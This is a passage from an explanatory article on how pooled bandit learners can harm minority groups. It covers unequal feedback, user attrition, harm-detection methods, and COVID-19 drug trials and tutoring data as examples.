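Li and colleagues also simulated scenarios in which the pooled learner did better. In the simplest, version 1 succeeds 40% of the time and version 2 60%, whatever the student's characteristics. In four others, the characteristics affect how well students do, but version 2 is still best for everyone. For example, versions 1 and 2 might succeed 40% and 60% of the time for one group, and 60% and 80% for the other.

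In all five scenarios, with 250 students and groups of equal size, the pooled learner chose the better version more often, by about five or six percentage points after adjusting for the number of features. When the groups needed different versions, the contextual learner's advantage was about 27 points. Given these results, it is reasonable to include one plausible feature even if it probably doesn't matter, provided the groups are similar in size.

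When no student characteristic mattered, the pooled learner did better because it used every student's result to estimate which option was best overall. The contextual learner also had to estimate whether the best option depended on the student, and it needed most of a class of 1,000 to catch up. Its average reward over the last 50 students was similar to the pooled learner's average over all 1,000.

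This disadvantage is greater for minority students. In every scenario, the contextual learner made worse choices for them as their share of the class shrank. When one version suited everyone, the size of the minority hardly affected the pooled learner's choices. Giving a learner data on group membership to protect a small group can therefore harm that group if its members need the same version as everyone else.

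Extra features also led the contextual learner to treat similar students differently, because it fitted chance patterns as if they were real differences between students. Li and colleagues compared students who differed only in characteristics that had no effect on their results. After 250 students, the largest difference in such students' chances of getting a particular version averaged between 10 and 16 percentage points with two features, and between 64 and 87 points with ten.

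### Replaying real homework experiments

The success rates in these scenarios are invented, so Li and colleagues also used records of experiments from ASSISTments, an online learning system. These experiments randomly assigned students to a control or an experimental condition, mostly in middle-school mathematics. Many varied what students saw after a wrong answer, such as the type of hint.

Li and colleagues divided students into quartiles by how often they had answered correctly in the past. In each round, they drew a student at random and let the bandit learner choose a condition. They then drew an outcome from the real students in the same quartile who had received that condition. They did this for two problem sets, with 320 and 129 students, and for two outcomes, whether students finished the homework and whether they finished it quickly.

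In the larger problem set, the condition with the higher overall completion rate was better for most students but worse for the top quartile. This group made up only 12% of the students in the experiment, because students who had never answered incorrectly never reached the part that differed between conditions. The pooled learner settled on the condition that was better overall, so it usually gave the top quartile the worse one.

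Completion rates differed only slightly between the contextual learner and the pooled learner. The contextual learner raised the top quartile's rate by about 0.044, or fewer than two of its 38 students, and lowered the average for all 320 students by less than 0.005, also fewer than two students. More than 70% of students in every quartile finished the homework under either condition, so the choice between conditions could have only a limited effect.

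When the outcome was instead how quickly the same students finished, the two conditions had almost the same average but differed a lot within three of the four quartiles. The pooled learner had trouble identifying the better condition, and the contextual learner made better choices for every quartile. This is expected near the break-even share. Group information made learning easier here, even though it gave the learner more to estimate.

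In the smaller problem set, for both outcomes, the condition that was better on average was worse for students whose records were in the bottom quartile. The contextual learner improved these students' results but slightly worsened the top quartile's when the outcome was finishing quickly. Across all four simulations, the two learners' average rewards differed by at most 0.075.

These results show that the problem can arise with plausible numbers, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. Li and colleagues chose the two problem sets because the effect of the condition seemed to vary between quartiles. Some of that variation may be chance. If the 38 students in the top quartile were split evenly between conditions, each completion rate would come from about 19 students. At a true rate of 85%, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The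 simulations use the observed rates as the true rates, so repeating them 1,000 times doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

Rafferty and colleagues replayed ten data sets from the same collection of experiments, without dividing the students into groups. Thompson sampling slightly improved the average outcome in eight of them. One quartile of students could still have done worse in any of those eight.

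### Biased feedback

In all these simulations, the learner received accurate feedback. Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, studied feedback biased against a minority by simulating an automated tutor with 10,000 students, 20% of whom wrote in non-standard English. Both groups started with the same ability, but the grader marked 5% of the minority's correct answers as wrong.

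The tutor estimates each student's ability from the graded answers and sets exercises at that level. Students learn most when the difficulty matches their true ability. The grading errors make minority students look weaker than they are, so the tutor gives them exercises that are too easy, and they learn less.

Kamalov and colleagues tested whether standard exploration methods would correct this. The table shows the results after 100 exercises, averaged over 50 runs, with ability measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

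| Method | Minority's final ability | How much less the minority gained than the majority |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 0.884 | 0.038 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.888 | 0.035 |
| UCB | 0.901 | 0.018 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.836 | 0.019 |

Epsilon-greedy made almost no difference to the gap between the two groups. UCB halved the gap, because its optimism led the tutor to set harder exercises. Thompson sampling also halved it, but by making both groups worse off. The majority's final ability fell from 0.922 to 0.856.

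This ranking depends on how the tutor estimates ability. When Kamalov and colleagues replaced their simple estimator with a neural network, the 5% error rate no longer produced an ability gap, although the tutor still underestimated the minority and gave it easier exercises. Thompson sampling now created a gap of 0.019. UCB made the exercises too hard for everyone and reduced the minority's final ability from 0.981 to 0.736.

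The evidence for the 5% error rate is limited. It comes from a test in which three small language models graded 40 correct answers, each written in both standard and second-language English. One model rejected two of the second-language answers, and the other two rejected none.

This set-up differs from one in which an option helps the majority and harms the minority. The tutor keeps a separate estimate for each student, so it isn't a pooled learner. Its choices also change what students can do later, which makes this a full reinforcement-learning problem. Most importantly, both groups benefit from the same policy of matching exercises to ability, and accurate grading would remove the disadvantage.

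The remedies differ for the same reason. Kamalov and colleagues nearly closed the gap, reducing it to 0.003, by giving students who seemed to be falling behind an occasional harder exercise and raising the tutor's estimate if they passed. This works because the tutor's estimate of those students is wrong, and another test can reveal the error. In the running example, the learner correctly estimates that B has the higher average, so further tests would only confirm it.

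Adding the same grading error to the running example would change little. If 5% of the minority's successes counted as failures, the minority's recorded success rates would be 0.475 under A and 0.285 under B. The recorded loss would fall from 0.20 to 0.19, and the break-even share from 66.7% to 65.5%. With an 80% majority, the learner would settle on B with or without the error.

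## What changes when the groups are sampled unevenly?

The break-even share is calculated for a learner that receives feedback from each group in proportion to its size. A minority can make up little of the data because it is small, because its members respond less often, or because they leave. A pooled learner can't distinguish these cases, but they have different effects.

If the minority is small but responds as often as the majority, the learner's averages are correct. If it responds less often, the averages are wrong, and the learner can settle on an option that is worse for the population as a whole. If harmed people leave, the population changes, and the option that harmed them can become the better one for those who remain.

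### The observed share

Suppose majority members return feedback at rate q and minority members at rate r. The majority's share of the feedback, or observed share, is then

observed share = sq / (sq + (1 − s)r)

Only the ratio of q to r affects the observed share. If both groups respond 10% of the time, the observed share equals the true share, and the learner just learns more slowly.

In the running example with a majority of 60%, B averages 0.48 and a learner with complete feedback settles on A. If minority members respond half as often as majority members, the majority's share of the feedback is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75, which is above the break-even share of two thirds. B then averages 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.525 in the feedback, while A still averages 0.50 because it works equally well for both groups, so the learner settles on B.

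This is a failure even by the usual standard of regret. Over a million rounds of B, the majority gains 60,000 successes and the minority loses 80,000, a net loss of 20,000. More data doesn't help, because it only narrows the learner's estimate around the wrong average.

Counting each missing response as a failure doesn't help either. If every majority member responds, the overall response rate is 80%, so A's average becomes 0.40 and B's becomes 0.42, which still leaves B ahead.

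B looks better whenever the ratio of majority to minority responses is greater than h/g, which is 2 in the running example. The table shows how low the minority's response rate has to be, relative to the majority's, for the learner to wrongly choose B.

| Share of people B helps | B's true average (A's is 0.50) | Learner settles on B if the harmed group's relative response rate is below |
|---|---|---|
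| 40% | 0.420 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.450 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.480 | 75% |
| 65% | 0.495 | 93% |

In the first row, B harms most people, but most of the feedback comes from the people it helps. The learner can also make the opposite error. With a majority of 80%, the learner would settle on A if minority members responded more than twice as often as majority members.

Reporting can differ widely between neighbourhoods. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) studied residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York and Chicago, and found that some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting rates were higher in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population. The threefold difference in speed is not quite a ratio of response rates, because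 a slow neighbourhood may still report a problem eventually. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) directly estimates the probability that flooding is reported, and finds that it ranges from about 0.1 to 0.9 between census tracts.

### Reweighting by response rate

A learner that knows each respondent's group can correct for unequal feedback by dividing each response by its group's response rate. Suppose 100 people get B. All 60 majority members respond and report 36 successes, while only 20 of the 40 minority members respond and report 6. Counting each minority response twice gives 36 + 12 = 48 successes out of 100, which is B's true average.

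*Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this correction using an auxiliary variable, such as group membership or time spent on a page, that explains why some outcomes are missing. The paper proves that the regret of any algorithm that ignores this variable can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In its simulation, the learner observed at least 80% of outcomes on average in every category, but the regret of ordinary UCB grew almost linearly. The corrected algorithm had much lower regret.

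The auxiliary variable can become available after the choice, so the correction doesn't require personalised choices. But it only corrects the average, so with a majority of 80%, a perfectly reweighted learner would still settle on B.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when very few members of a group respond. If 1,000 people get B and only 2% of the 400 minority members among them respond, each of the eight minority responses counts 50 times. Changing one of them from failure to success raises B's estimated average by 0.05, which is more than the true gap of 0.02. If nobody in the group responds, there are no responses to reweight. A doubly robust estimator, which also predicts the missing outcomes, is correct in the long run if either the response rates or the predictions are correct.

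A harder problem arises when people stay silent because of their outcome. Of 100 minority members who get B, 30 succeed and 70 fail. Suppose all 30 who succeed respond, but only 20 of those who fail do. The recorded success rate is then 30/50, or 60%. Doubling the weight of these responses to offset the 50% response rate leaves that 60% unchanged, so B appears to work as well for the minority as for the majority. If everyone who gets A responds, the learner compares 60% for B with 50% for A and settles on B. Mahrooghi and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because of severe side effects.

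They can correct for this too, but only with an auxiliary variable that varies enough with the outcome and, once the outcome is known, has no influence on whether people respond. They acknowledge that the estimation is difficult and needs a lot of data.

The response rate may also be unknown. An operator who assigns the options can count how many people in each group got one and how many responded, but a city that relies on voluntary reports cannot tell whether a neighbourhood with few reports has few problems or just reports few of them. Liu and colleagues estimated reporting rates from duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the rate of further reports about it shows how readily people there report problems.

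Sometimes the learner's own decisions determine whose outcomes are missing. For example, a lender doesn't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems that fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. The difference between groups in the completed data can then be smaller than the true difference. The paper proves that the true difference stays below a chosen limit if the difference in the completed data is held to half that limit and the prediction errors for rejected people are bounded. However, the system doesn't observe those errors.

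### When harmed people leave

Unlike non-response, departure changes who the learner serves. Suppose a service with the running example's two options gains 60 majority members and 40 minority members every month. Each month it also loses 20% of the minority members who are getting B and 10% of all other users.

Under A, the service settles at 600 majority and 400 minority members. B would average 0.48 for these 1,000 people, so A is better. Under B, the minority shrinks to 200 and the majority's share rises to 75%. B then averages 0.525 for the remaining 800 users, so B is better. Whichever option the service has used for a long time is better on average for its current users.

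A trial of B can itself change the ranking. If the service gives everyone B for four months, the minority falls from 400 to about 282 and the majority's share rises to 68%, just above the break-even share. A new randomised comparison among current users would then favour B, even with complete feedback. If the service instead assigned A and B at random every month, minority members would leave at an average rate of 15%, and the ranking would change after nine months.

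Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this feedback loop for prediction models such as speech recognisers. These models usually learn by minimising their average error, to which a small group contributes little. If the group's error rate is high, more of its members leave, so the next model trains on even less of their data. In their notation, the expected number of users in group k changes as

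λ_k(next) = λ_k × ν(R_k) + b_k

where R_k is the group's average error, ν(R_k) is the fraction of its members who stay, and b_k is the number of newcomers. The monthly example above has the same form.

They showed that the loop can start even when two groups are equal in size and the model serves them equally well. Suppose a model must choose a single number, and one group wants −1 and the other wants +1. Choosing 0 treats them equally. If the model minimises squared error and retention falls exponentially with error, any small imbalance in group size moves the number towards the larger group, so more of the smaller group leaves and the imbalance grows. If the model minimises absolute error, it moves all the way to the larger group's number as soon as one group outnumbers the other. A bandit learner's choice changes just as abruptly at the break-even share.

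One simulation started with 1,000 users in each group, and it was possible for a single classifier to be accurate for both. Small random differences in accuracy grew, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. A model trained to give more weight to large errors stayed about 80% accurate for the worse-off group.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested a text autocomplete system in their main experiment. They trained language models on 366,361 tweets, varying the proportion in African-American English from 10% to 90%. They then asked 1,000 online workers to type tweets in either African-American or Standard-American English using one of the models, rate their satisfaction, and say whether they would keep using the system. From these answers, they simulated how the two user groups would change over time. Giving more weight to large errors raised the minority's median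 satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85. The majority's satisfaction and retention fell only slightly.

This is evidence that the quality of a model affects whether people say they would stay, but nobody actually left a service. The experiment also assigned workers a dialect, so many may have been typing in one they don't use themselves.

Later work has used data from real services. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) modelled a recommender that serves a majority and a niche group. Members of either group become more likely to return after a good recommendation and less likely after a bad one. If the majority's share exceeds a threshold, the niche group eventually stops coming altogether. When the two groups are equally active and their average profiles are equally strong, the threshold is 1/(1 + c), where c is the similarity between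 the profiles. A similarity of 0.5 gives a threshold of two thirds, and 0.25 gives four fifths. The more alike the groups look, the harder it is for the recommender to serve them differently. If the profiles point in opposite directions, both groups stay.

Shashidhar and colleagues fitted the model to about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, where listeners with niche tastes had left at a higher rate. The pattern was consistent with their theory, but other causes could also produce it.

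People harmed by a service don't always leave it. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) examines an online platform where minority drivers faced discrimination. Minority drivers were more likely than others to continue using the platform, and new minority drivers were no more likely to quit than other new drivers. People may stay with a service that treats them badly if their alternatives are worse. If they stay, the ranking of the options doesn't change, but the harm continues.

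Leaving can also benefit the group that leaves. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several services that compete for the same groups. Each group tends to end up with a single service, which then learns to serve it better. In the running example, a competitor that offered A could attract the minority and restore its success rate to 0.50.

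But competition doesn't guarantee this. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proves that when people choose a service mostly out of habit or loyalty, a learner can have no errors on its own users and arbitrarily large errors on the whole population. It gets no data on the people it would serve badly, so it can't learn to serve them better.

### Total reward and average reward

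A bandit learner scores each round separately, so whether a person returns does not affect the score. A reinforcement learner with a long horizon can account for departures, but its objective determines whether they count as losses or gains.

In the monthly example, A produces 500 successes a month from 1,000 users, while B eventually produces 420 from 800. A learner that maximises total successes chooses A, because a person who leaves produces no further reward, but one that maximises the success rate of current users chooses B, whose rate is 0.525 compared with 0.50 for A. When a minority member with a success rate of 0.30 leaves, the average among the remaining users rises.

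However, adding up reward doesn't always protect the minority. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender that collects clicks from each user until the user leaves. In its worked example, a user leaves the first time they don't click, so a person who clicks with probability p produces p/(1 − p) clicks on average. With A, everyone averages one click before leaving. With B, majority members average 1.5 and minority members 0.43. The majority's gain is now 0.50 and the minority's loss 0.57, so the break-even share falls from 67% to 53%. B keeps majority members longer, and their extra clicks can outweigh the clicks lost when minority members leave early.

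The table compares the break-even shares under different objectives. For a service that people can leave, the share is the majority's share of newcomers.

| What the learner maximises | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| Success rate, if nobody leaves | 67% |
| Success rate of current users, after a long period of B | 50% |
| Total successes per newcomer, if B doubles the rate at which minority members leave | 78% |
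| Total successes per newcomer, if everyone leaves after their first failure | 53% |

With 80% of newcomers in the majority, all of these objectives favour B. Maximising total reward can raise the threshold, but large gains for the majority can still outweigh harm to the minority. Many reinforcement learners also discount future reward. In the third row, discounting it by 10% a month lowers the threshold to 75%.

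In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the best option changes over time as users leave. One type of reader, making up 40% of users, clicks on economics articles 50% of the time and sports articles 40% of the time. The other type clicks on economics 28% of the time and sports 39%. The best policy recommends sports at first and switches to economics at about the seventh article, because the readers who remain are slightly more likely to be the first type. Always recommending sports is almost as good. The guaranteed advantage of switching is about 12 clicks per million users.

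A learner's choices can also change how well people do later, even if nobody leaves. *Fair Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions* (Tang, Ho and Liu, 2020) studies an institution that divides a resource, such as loans, between groups. A group's past share affects its future rewards and a measure of fairness. The paper proves that UCB, Thompson sampling and a related algorithm, EXP3, have linear regret if they ignore this effect.

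A simplified example without the fairness measure shows why. Suppose a resource is divided between two groups, and each unit earns 1/(1 + p), where p is the receiving group's current share. Giving everything to one group earns 0.50 per unit, while splitting the resource equally earns 0.67. A standard bandit algorithm treats each group's reward as fixed, so it looks for a single best group and misses the equal split. Tang and colleagues' alternative works in phases that reduce the influence of earlier choices on its estimates, and its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The method needs regular measurements of how each group is doing, which a pooled learner doesn't have.

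*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) summarises research showing that equalising results in every round can fail to produce fairness over the whole period, and can even harm the disadvantaged group.

### Why monitoring the average misses the harm

In the running example with an 80% majority, an operator who watches only the average success rate would conclude that switching everyone from A to B was an improvement.

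Departures can make a harmful switch look like a temporary setback. In the monthly example, the average falls from 0.50 to 0.48 when B is introduced, passes 0.50 again after four months, and approaches 0.525. This rise occurs only because harmed people leave, since no individual's chance of success changes after the switch. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a similar effect on Reddit, where opinion can appear to shift because of a change in who is still posting.

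In this example, the loss would be visible in the number of active users, which falls from 1,000 to 800. Some services measure departures directly. In an experiment on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit, *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) counts users as lost if they were active before the test but never during it.

Experiments with formal safety checks have the same weakness. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated randomised trials with 2,000 participants and one check for harm at the halfway point. The treatment had no effect on the majority but harmed a minority. When the harmed group made up 10% of participants, the check stopped fewer than 20% of trials, even when the harm was as large as one standard deviation of the outcome.

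The average effect in such a trial is 0.1 standard deviations. With 500 people in each arm at the halfway point, the expected test statistic is about 1.6, and the trial stops only if the statistic exceeds 2.37. A test on the 100 minority members alone would have an expected statistic of about 5. In the running example, the check would be even less likely to stop the trial, because B improves the average. A test that limits false alarms to 5% would stop that trial less than 5% of the time.

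Adam and colleagues developed a method called CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously) to detect harm to a group that nobody has identified in advance. It first uses machine learning to estimate the treatment's effect on each participant from characteristics such as age or region. The estimate for each person leaves out that person's own outcome, so that a bad result due to chance doesn't increase its own weight. CLASH then gives the participant the weight

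w = 1 − Φ((δ − estimated effect) / standard error)

where a positive effect means harm, δ is the smallest harm of interest, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The weight is roughly the probability that the treatment harms people like this participant by more than δ. With δ = 0.1, an estimated harm of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 give a weight of 0.98. An estimated benefit of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1 give a weight of 0.02. CLASH then applies an ordinary stopping test to the weighted data, so the people who appear to be harmed largely determine the result.

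Adam and colleagues tested CLASH in simulated trials with 4,000 participants, 12.5% of them in the harmed group, and three checks. It stopped harmful trials more often than the ordinary test did, without stopping harmless trials more often. When the harm was large, it did as well as a test that was given the harmed group's membership.

CLASH was also applied to data from a technology company's experiment with a software update on 500,000 users. The update made the user experience much worse in one of eight regions, slightly worse in three and better in two. With a check after every 20,000 participants, CLASH would have stopped the experiment at 40,000, compared with 60,000 for the ordinary test. The harm eventually showed in the average too, so the benefit of CLASH in this case was an earlier warning.

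CLASH needs recorded characteristics that predict who is harmed, and it may miss harm in very small trials or when there are hundreds of characteristics. It also needs outcomes from the harmed group. If 10% of participants belong to that group and respond half as often as the rest, they provide only about 5% of the data. A bandit learner also collects little data on an option it abandons. Even when CLASH detects harm, someone has to decide whether to stop the experiment for everyone, stop it only for the harmed group, or continue because the benefits are large enough.

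Reports from individuals can also help find harmed groups. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a group's share of incident reports is larger than its share of the population. Their method identified groups already known to be at higher risk in mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, using a fraction of the original data. The method requires an assumption about how readily each group reports. If a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given incident, its true risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

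Under-reporting can also cause this method to miss harm. In the running example with an 80% majority, B fails for 70% of the minority and 40% of the majority. If everyone reports their failures, the minority makes up 20% of users but 30% of reports, so it is visibly overrepresented. If minority members report half as often, their share of reports falls to 18%, and the group that B harms appears to have slightly fewer problems than average.

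## How often do real options help most people and harm a few?

Many real options work better for some people than for others, but they put a majority and a minority in conflict only if they help one group and harm the other. Two drug trials from the COVID-19 pandemic provide plausible examples, while a very large study of online tutoring found almost none.

### Effects that vary in size and effects that change sign

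Statisticians use the term quantitative interaction for cases where an option helps every group but by different amounts. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* gives the example of tamoxifen, which helps women with either of two types of early breast cancer but helps women with one type more. In a qualitative interaction, the effect changes sign, so the option is better for one group and worse for another.

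A pooled learner can harm a minority while improving the average only if an option's effect has opposite signs in the two groups. If option B raises the success rate by 0.10 for the majority and by 0.02 for the minority, B is better for both groups. It therefore has the higher average whatever their sizes, and a learner with group labels would also choose it for both.

Whether an effect varies in size can depend on how researchers measure it. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 10% in one group and from 4% to 2% in another. It halves the risk in both groups but saves ten lives per 100 people in the first and two in the second. On either measure, the effect has the same sign in both groups.

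### Why subgroup findings are often false

A trial large enough to measure an average effect is usually too small to measure the effect in each subgroup. Suppose a drug helps everyone equally, and a trial has a 90% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level. If researchers divide the participants into ten equal subgroups, the drug has about a 15% chance of appearing harmful in any given subgroup and about an 81% chance of appearing harmful in at least one.

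The proper way to check a claimed subgroup effect is to test for an interaction, meaning a difference between the effects in two groups that is larger than chance would explain. Few subgroup claims pass this test. *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* reviewed 207 trials with subgroup analyses. In 64 of them, the researchers claimed a subgroup effect on their main outcome. They reported a statistically significant interaction test in only six of those 64 trials, and had correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only four.

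Even when a trial's own data support a subgroup claim, later studies may not confirm it. Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims*, found 117 such claims in the abstracts of published trials. The trials' own data supported 46 of them. Other researchers had tried to confirm only five of those 46, and none of the attempts succeeded. Five is a small number, and a follow-up study can be too small to detect a real difference.

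Real reversals are easy to miss for the same reason. In the running example, where B lowers the minority's success rate from 0.50 to 0.30, a randomised trial would need about 900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm within the minority. If B lowered the rate only to 0.45, it would need about 15,600. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* says that two common tests for qualitative interactions are biased and not very powerful. According to *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects*, changes of sign may be uncommon, but how often treatment effects vary at all is "unknown and perhaps unknowable".

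### Dexamethasone in the RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY was a large British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. One of the treatments was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, randomly assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone for up to ten days and 4,321 to usual care alone. They then compared deaths within 28 days:

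| Support when the patient entered the trial | Share of patients | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive ventilation | 16% | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 60% | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 24% | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |
| All patients | 100% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |

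The rate ratio adjusts for age, and a value below 1 favours dexamethasone. The drug saved lives among patients on oxygen or a ventilator. Among the remaining 24%, who received neither, a larger share died with dexamethasone than without it. But the confidence interval runs from an 8% lower death rate to a 55% higher one, so the trial doesn't establish that dexamethasone harmed these patients. Horby and colleagues reported no benefit for them and "the possibility of harm".

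The evidence that the effect varies is much stronger. If dexamethasone had the same proportional effect at every level of respiratory support, a trend at least as strong as the one in the table would occur in fewer than one trial in a thousand. This was also one of only six comparisons that Horby and colleagues planned in advance.

There is also a plausible biological reason. Horby and colleagues suggest that the immune response causes much of the damage in later and more severe illness, while the virus matters more early on. A drug that dampens the immune response could then help at one stage and not at another. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* reports that, in the same trial, higher doses of this type of drug harmed patients who were short of oxygen but not on ventilatory support. This fits the idea that the effect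 depends on severity, but it concerns a different dose and doesn't settle whether the standard dose harms patients who need no oxygen.

A pooled learner rewarded for each patient alive after 28 days would have chosen dexamethasone, because 77.1% of patients survived with it and 74.3% without it. If the unadjusted death rates reflect the drug's effect, it raised survival by 4.8 percentage points among patients with respiratory support and lowered it by 3.7 points among the others. With these effects, the drug raises overall survival when more than 3.7/(4.8 + 3.7), or 44%, of patients have respiratory support, and 76% did.

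For every 1,000 patients like those in the trial, giving everyone dexamethasone would prevent about 37 deaths in the majority and cause about nine in the minority. Giving it only to patients with respiratory support would prevent the 37 deaths without causing the nine. Medical guidelines recommended this type of drug for patients who needed oxygen, and doctors could follow them because they knew who was on oxygen.

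These figures are more precise than the evidence supports, since the true effect on the minority could be zero or even a benefit. But the uncertainty wouldn't change the learner's choice. If dexamethasone raised the minority's death rate by 55%, the top of the confidence interval, the break-even share would still be only about 61%.

The choice of reward also matters. *Dexamethasone in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19* lists the deaths in RECOVERY week by week. After seven days, 4.6% of the patients without respiratory support had died with dexamethasone and 4.5% with usual care. The difference appeared only later, so a learner rewarded for one-week survival would have had almost no evidence of it. A learner rewarded for keeping patients off ventilators might even have recorded a small benefit, since 5.0% of the same group later needed some form of ventilation with dexamethasone and 6.3%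 with usual care, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Heparin, and a trial that kept the groups apart

Hospitals often give patients a low dose of heparin to prevent blood clots. Because clots were common in COVID-19, three international trials, REMAP-CAP, ACTIV-4a and ATTACC, tested whether the higher dose normally used to treat clots would help. The trials used matching protocols and combined their data.

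*Therapeutic Anticoagulation with Heparin in Critically Ill Patients with Covid-19* (Goligher, Bradbury and McVerry, 2021) reported the results for patients in intensive care or on equivalent support. *Therapeutic Anticoagulation with Heparin in Noncritically Ill Patients with Covid-19* (Lawler, Goligher and colleagues, 2021) reported the results for other hospital patients. The main outcome was the number of days, up to day 21, that a patient spent without organ support such as a ventilator. Death in hospital counted as the worst result. An odds ratio above 1 means that patients did better on the higher dose.

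| | Critically ill | Not critically ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 1,098 | 2,219 |
| Odds ratio (95% credible interval) | 0.83 (0.67–1.03) | 1.27 (1.03–1.58) |
| Probability that the higher dose is better | 5.0% | 98.6% |
| Major bleeding, higher dose and usual care | 3.8% and 2.3% | 1.9% and 0.9% |

This is somewhat stronger evidence than the dexamethasone result that a treatment can help some patients and harm others. There was a 95% probability that the higher dose made critically ill patients worse off. Goligher and colleagues suggest that this dose may have worsened bleeding in already inflamed lungs.

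The trial was adaptive, meaning that its results could change the treatment of later patients. As in a bandit problem, the researchers therefore had to decide whether to pool data across groups. They defined the groups in advance: critically ill patients, and other patients divided by their level of D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting. Their statistical model estimated a separate effect for each group but linked the estimates through an overall effect. The more similar the groups' results were, the closer the model moved each estimate to the overall one, which let each group benefit from the others' data.

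Every month, the researchers checked the results for each group. They would stop for success if the probability that the higher dose was better exceeded 99%. They would stop for futility if the probability that the odds ratio was below 1.2 exceeded 95%, because even a real benefit would then be small. These rules applied to each group separately, except the patients whose D-dimer level was unknown.

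Two of the three trials could also shift assignments towards the option that was doing better, as a bandit learner does. In November 2020, REMAP-CAP cut a critically ill patient's probability of being assigned the higher dose to 38.8%. A month later, the researchers stopped enrolling critically ill patients because of futility. They kept enrolling other patients until the results met the rule for success.

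A pooled learner could have settled on either treatment, depending on its reward and its mix of patients. Suppose the reward is survival to hospital discharge. Goligher and colleagues estimated that the higher dose lowered survival by 4.1 percentage points among the critically ill. *Thromboembolic prevention and anticoagulant therapy during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a gain of 1.3 points for the others. Both estimates are uncertain enough to include no effect, but if they are correct, the higher dose improves average survival only when more than 76% of patients are not critically ill. Such patients made up only 67% of those analysed, so the learner would have settled on usual care for everyone. In a hospital where they made up 80%, it would have settled on the higher dose for everyone, including the critically ill, whom that dose probably harms.

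A later analysis of 3,320 patients from these trials, *Heterogeneous treatment effects of therapeutic-dose heparin in patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023), found that the therapeutic dose was more likely to help patients who were less ill or had a lower body-mass index, and more likely to harm those who were sicker or had a higher one. According to an NHS summary of *Therapeutic Anticoagulation with Heparin in Noncritically Ill Patients with Covid-19*, most critically ill patients were in the UK, while most of the moderately ill were in the US and Brazil. Some of the difference in effect could therefore come from other differences between these populations rather than from severity.

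### A million students and few reversals

Evidence from education suggests that options that help some people and harm others may be rare in some settings. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studied an online tutoring system that helps students after a wrong answer, for example with a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words. Each question had several kinds of help available. The researchers first assigned help at random, then used the results to choose the best kind for each question, which every student who got that question wrong would receive.

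In 166,000 live practice sessions, this pooled policy did better than random help in all six science courses. In biology, the share of second attempts that were correct rose from 58.5% to 68.3%. The test didn't compare the pooled policy with a personalised one, so it can't show whether the chosen help was worse for some students.

Schmucker and colleagues examined this separately, using existing data from 420,000 students. For each question, they identified the help that was best on average and compared it with each alternative. They used a machine-learning model to predict from characteristics such as ability and response time which students would do better with the alternative. They then estimated whether giving those students the alternative would improve results.

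Personalising significantly improved students' second attempts for three of about 7,500 kinds of help for specific questions, and their estimated ability for one. It did not significantly improve the practice-session completion rate for any of them.

Effects varied in size more often than this. For 10.3% of the kinds of help, the effect on estimated ability, compared with no help, varied with how far the student was into the session. For 8.0%, it varied with the student's ability at the time. But most of this variation either didn't change which kind of help was best for a given student, or changed it too weakly to detect.

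That last possibility matters because even a data set this large contains little data on any single question. Suppose 1,000 students received each of two kinds of help, and one fifth of them belonged to a group that needed the less popular kind. Within that group, the comparison would be between 200 students who received one kind and 200 who received the other. With success rates near 50%, the less popular kind would have to be about 12 percentage points better for them for a one-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

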